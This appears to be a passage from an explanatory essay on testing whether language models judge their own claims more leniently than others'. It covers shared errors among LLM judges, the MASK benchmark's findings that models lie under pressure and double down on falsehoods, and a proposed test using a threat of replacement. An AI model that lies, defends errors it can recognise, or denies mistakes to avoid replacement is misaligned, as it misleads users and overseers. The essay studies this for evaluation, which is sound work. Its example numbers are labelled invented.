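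Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. Judges accepted more answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and acceptance. Accuracy explains some of this, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama answered 51% of the multiple-choice version of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

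Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models, pairing only models from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They caution that these results are correlations, and that they could measure similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

Polling more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

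In the procedure above, the tester already knows which claims are false, so a second model can't mislead anyone about that. If the second model rejects a false claim that the first model endorses in a fresh context, at least one model can detect the error, and the first model either lacks the knowledge to see it or is being lenient. If both models endorse the claim, the tester learns little.

Without an answer key, two endorsements of an answer look like confirmation. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key for judging the others. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the wrong answers they shared with it. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. They advise checking error rates against ground truth for each pair of judge and model. A tester with few verified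 claims can at least use them to estimate how often the second judge accepts the tested model's mistakes.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester runs the procedure and gets the endorsement rates below. All of these numbers are invented.

| Claims | Original conversation | Fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own false claims | 80% | 50% |
| The model's own true claims | 95% | 85% |
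| Another model's false claims | not applicable | 40% |

The endorsement gap on false claims is 80 − 50 = 30 points. The model also endorsed 10 points fewer of its true claims in the fresh context. Since nothing is wrong with those claims, the drop suggests that the model is harsher in general when someone pastes in a claim without context. If this harshness costs false claims 10 points too, 20 points are left:

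(80 − 50) − (95 − 85) = 20

In the fresh context, the model endorsed 50% of its own false claims but only 40% of the other model's. If it is lenient towards its own text, the impartial rate for its own false claims would be 40%, and the gap would be 40 points before the correction for harshness. The test would then understate how much the original conversation raised the model's endorsement, because some of the bias is also present in the fresh context.

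Each of these subtractions depends on assumptions that could be wrong.

The first is that harshness lowers the endorsement rates of true and false claims by the same number of points. The model endorsed nearly all of its true claims at first, so few of them may have been close to rejection, while many of the false ones may have been. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the number of endorsements for each rejection. On the true claims, the odds fell from 19 to about 5.7, a factor of 3.35. If the odds on the false claims fell by the same factor, they would go from 4 to about 1.2, an endorsement rate of 54%. The model endorsed 50% of them, so general harshness would explain all but about 4 of the 30 points.

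A tester can't know in advance which scale is right, but can avoid the problem by choosing harder true claims. If the model endorses about 80% of its true claims in the original conversation, the same rate as for its false claims, a larger drop on the false ones can't come from the choice of scale.

The comparison also depends on the other model's false claims being as easy for the model to reject as its own. The model presumably made its own false claims because it found them plausible, and it may find another model's mistakes less plausible, regardless of whose wording they are in. Roytburg and colleagues met a similar difficulty with their proxy answers. The reworded claims help separate the effect of wording from that of plausibility. If the model endorses 40% of the reworded versions of its own false claims, wording probably explains the 10-point difference, but if it still endorses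 50%, it more likely finds these particular mistakes convincing.

Leniency may also extend to the model's true claims. If it added 10 points to those too, the impartial rate for them would be 75% instead of 85%, and the correction for harshness would be 20 points. The corrected gap would be 40 − 20 = 20, the same as before. Leniency makes the corrected gap too low only if it is greater for false claims than for true ones. The tester needs the other model's true claims to check whether it is.

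With 100 claims of each kind and one verdict per claim, the 20-point remainder has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 35 points. The 10-point difference between the two models' false claims could easily be due to chance, and reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take nearly 400 claims from each model. Asking about the same 100 claims many times improves the estimate for each claim but doesn't make up for having only 100 claims.

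### Reading the verdicts

If a model consistently rejects its own false claim in a fresh context and still endorses true ones, it was able to recognise the error under that prompt. It may not have been able to do so in the original context, because a prompt that isolates one claim, like the questions about GPT-4's factors, has already picked out the claim to check.

Tsui divides self-correction into three parts: knowing how to identify and fix the error, applying that knowledge to text in the model's own turn, and a trigger for a second look, such as the word "Wait". If a model rejects its answer in a fresh context, that is evidence of the first part only. If it has only that part, whether it was "able" to correct itself in the original conversation depends on what one means by ability. Someone who missed a typo, but would have seen it at once if shown the line, was able to catch it in one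 sense and not in another.

Endorsement afresh is harder to interpret. In the invented example, a rate of 50% could mean that the model endorses half of the claims every time and rejects the other half every time, or that it tosses a coin over each one. Only repeated draws can separate these. Together with the reworded claims, they suggest different explanations for a single false claim:

| Verdicts on the model's own false claim, afresh | Likely explanation |
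|---|---|
| Vary from one draw to the next, in any wording | The model doesn't know |
| Endorsed nearly every time, in any wording | The model has a stable false belief |
| Endorsed in its own wording, rejected in an accurate paraphrase | The model is lenient towards familiar text |
| Rejected nearly every time, in any wording | The model can recognise the error |

The model's claim that Willis Smith had a degree from Dartmouth looks like a stable false belief, though a single verdict can't establish that. Zhang and colleagues did not count cases like this as snowballing, because the model had not rejected the claim when asked about it separately. The same rule is sensible for re-asking. If a model endorses a claim in both the original conversation and a fresh context, its agreement is not evidence that it was defending something it could recognize as wrong. The agreement doesn't rule this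 out either, since the model may have been too lenient towards its own claim both times.

None of these patterns shows an intent to deceive. The model rejected the claim in a separate conversation, which does not prove that it disbelieved the claim while defending it. Khullar and colleagues add that ruling out scheming does not rule out behaviour that looks like it.

### Adding a reason to lie

A test for lying needs to give the model some reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed such a test in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. They don't claim that models believe things as people do, but take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to say something else, provided that it answers related questions consistently.

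Ren and colleagues use 1,500 examples, each about a fact that someone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first receives a prompt that makes the false answer useful, for instance by asking it to write something persuasive for a client or an employer. In separate conversations, they ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. Another model extracts the answer from each reply. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief and don't count its statement as a lie. They count evasive replies separately.

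MASK's neutral questions amount to asking again in a fresh context, but its other prompts give the model a motive to lie. In re-asking, the only pressure may be that the model has already made the claim and a user is disputing it. One of MASK's six kinds of prompt, "Doubling Down", comes closer to re-asking because it tests whether a model will stand by a falsehood it stated earlier.

Many models contradicted their neutral answers under pressure. Grok 2 did so in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate on the neutral questions (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

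Part of that second correlation arises because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no consistent belief, the correlation weakened. It disappeared when they also applied a stricter test of honesty, which counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten runs. So MASK gives good evidence that knowledgeable models aren't necessarily honest, and weaker evidence that more capable models are less honest.

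The ten runs also show why a tester should repeat the original conversation as well as the fresh one. Counting a lie in any of the runs raised GPT-4o's lying rate from 44.5% to 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%. But the tester has to use the same number of runs and the same counting rule for both conversations. If a claim counts as upheld when the model defends it in any of ten original conversations, but the model judges it only once in a fresh context, random variation alone would create a gap.

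Ren and colleagues checked their labels by sending GPT-4o a follow-up message that removed the pressure, for example by telling it to step out of its assigned persona, and asked whether its earlier statement was true. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had labelled honest or lying. GPT-4o therefore often admitted a falsehood in the same conversation where it had stated it. This suggests that it had maintained those falsehoods more because of the persona than because they appeared in its own turn. A tester could send the same follow-up in a disputed conversation before opening a new one.

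MASK doesn't measure intent either. Ren and colleagues write the motive into the scenario and assume that a false statement made there is intended to mislead, which is reasonable when a model drafts a false press statement. The extraction step also introduces errors. In 150 examples that they labelled by hand, the automated final result matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

The benchmark's answer key could also contain shared errors, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the answers and a person looked one up only when the two models disagreed. Such errors would distort the accuracy scores but not the lie rates, which compare a model's statement with its own neutral answer.

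For MASK, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that offer new evidence for the false answer, because a model might honestly change its mind. This rule matters for re-asking because a disputed conversation often contains that kind of material. The model may have argued for its claim, or the user may have mentioned a detail that seems to support it, and a fresh context with only the claim leaves this out. To find out how much the argument contributed, the tester can paste it into a second fresh context without saying who wrote it. If the model then endorses the claim, the argument itself probably persuaded it.

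### A double standard or a by-product of training

If a gap remains after all these checks, on many topics and with several wordings of the prompt, there is a good case for calling it a defect of intellectual honesty. Intellectual honesty requires people to hold their own claims to the standard they apply to everyone else's, and people can fail at it without lying. A referee who rejects a rival's proof for a flaw that he overlooks in his own fails at it even if he never notices. A model with a persistent gap likewise accepts a claim in its own turn that it would reject from a stranger.

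On this view it doesn't matter whether the model intends anything. Ren and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, which are its tendencies to act in certain ways under specific conditions. A persistent gap is a propensity because the model has the knowledge but tends not to use it when someone disputes its work, which is when the user most needs it.

The opposing case is that the gap is a by-product of how developers train models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models make further false claims to support an earlier one because training teaches them to stay consistent with the text so far, and Tsui found almost no examples of self-correction in ordinary post-training data. Khullar and colleagues add that developers train models to behave like coherent agents, and that this coherence can distort the models' judgement of their own work. A model trained this way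 would defend a false claim for the same reason that it keeps a character's name the same throughout a story.

The comparison with the referee is also imperfect, because he could remember what he said about his rival's proof and notice the inconsistency, while a model defending its claim has no access to the verdict it would give in a fresh context. The model's behaviour also doesn't look much like self-protection. When another model contradicted it, Gemma moved more than twice as far as it should have, which would be odd if it were trying to defend its answers.

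The by-product account is also incomplete. If models only stayed consistent with whatever is in their own turn, they would be as lenient towards another model's patch placed there as towards their own, but in the coding experiments they usually weren't. Something about text the model actually wrote must matter too, perhaps that the model finds it more predictable.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what the model does and the other is about why. A persistent gap means that users can't rely on the model to assess its own claims fairly, even if the gap comes from training. Calling the model a liar also implies that it would mislead people in new situations where it had something to gain, and the by-product explanation gives no reason to expect that.

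A tester can try to distinguish dishonesty from a habit of consistency by changing the consequences of admitting a mistake. The same disputed claim could appear in two versions of the original conversation, one with neutral instructions and one whose instructions say that the operator will replace the assistant if it makes a mistake. If the gap between the model's answers in the original conversation and in a fresh context comes only from a habit of consistency, it should be about the same size for both versions. A gap that widens under the threat of replacement would be closer to lying as MASK defines it. Even that would not be conclusive, because people with something to lose often deny their mistakes in the text that models learn from, and a model could be reproducing that pattern.
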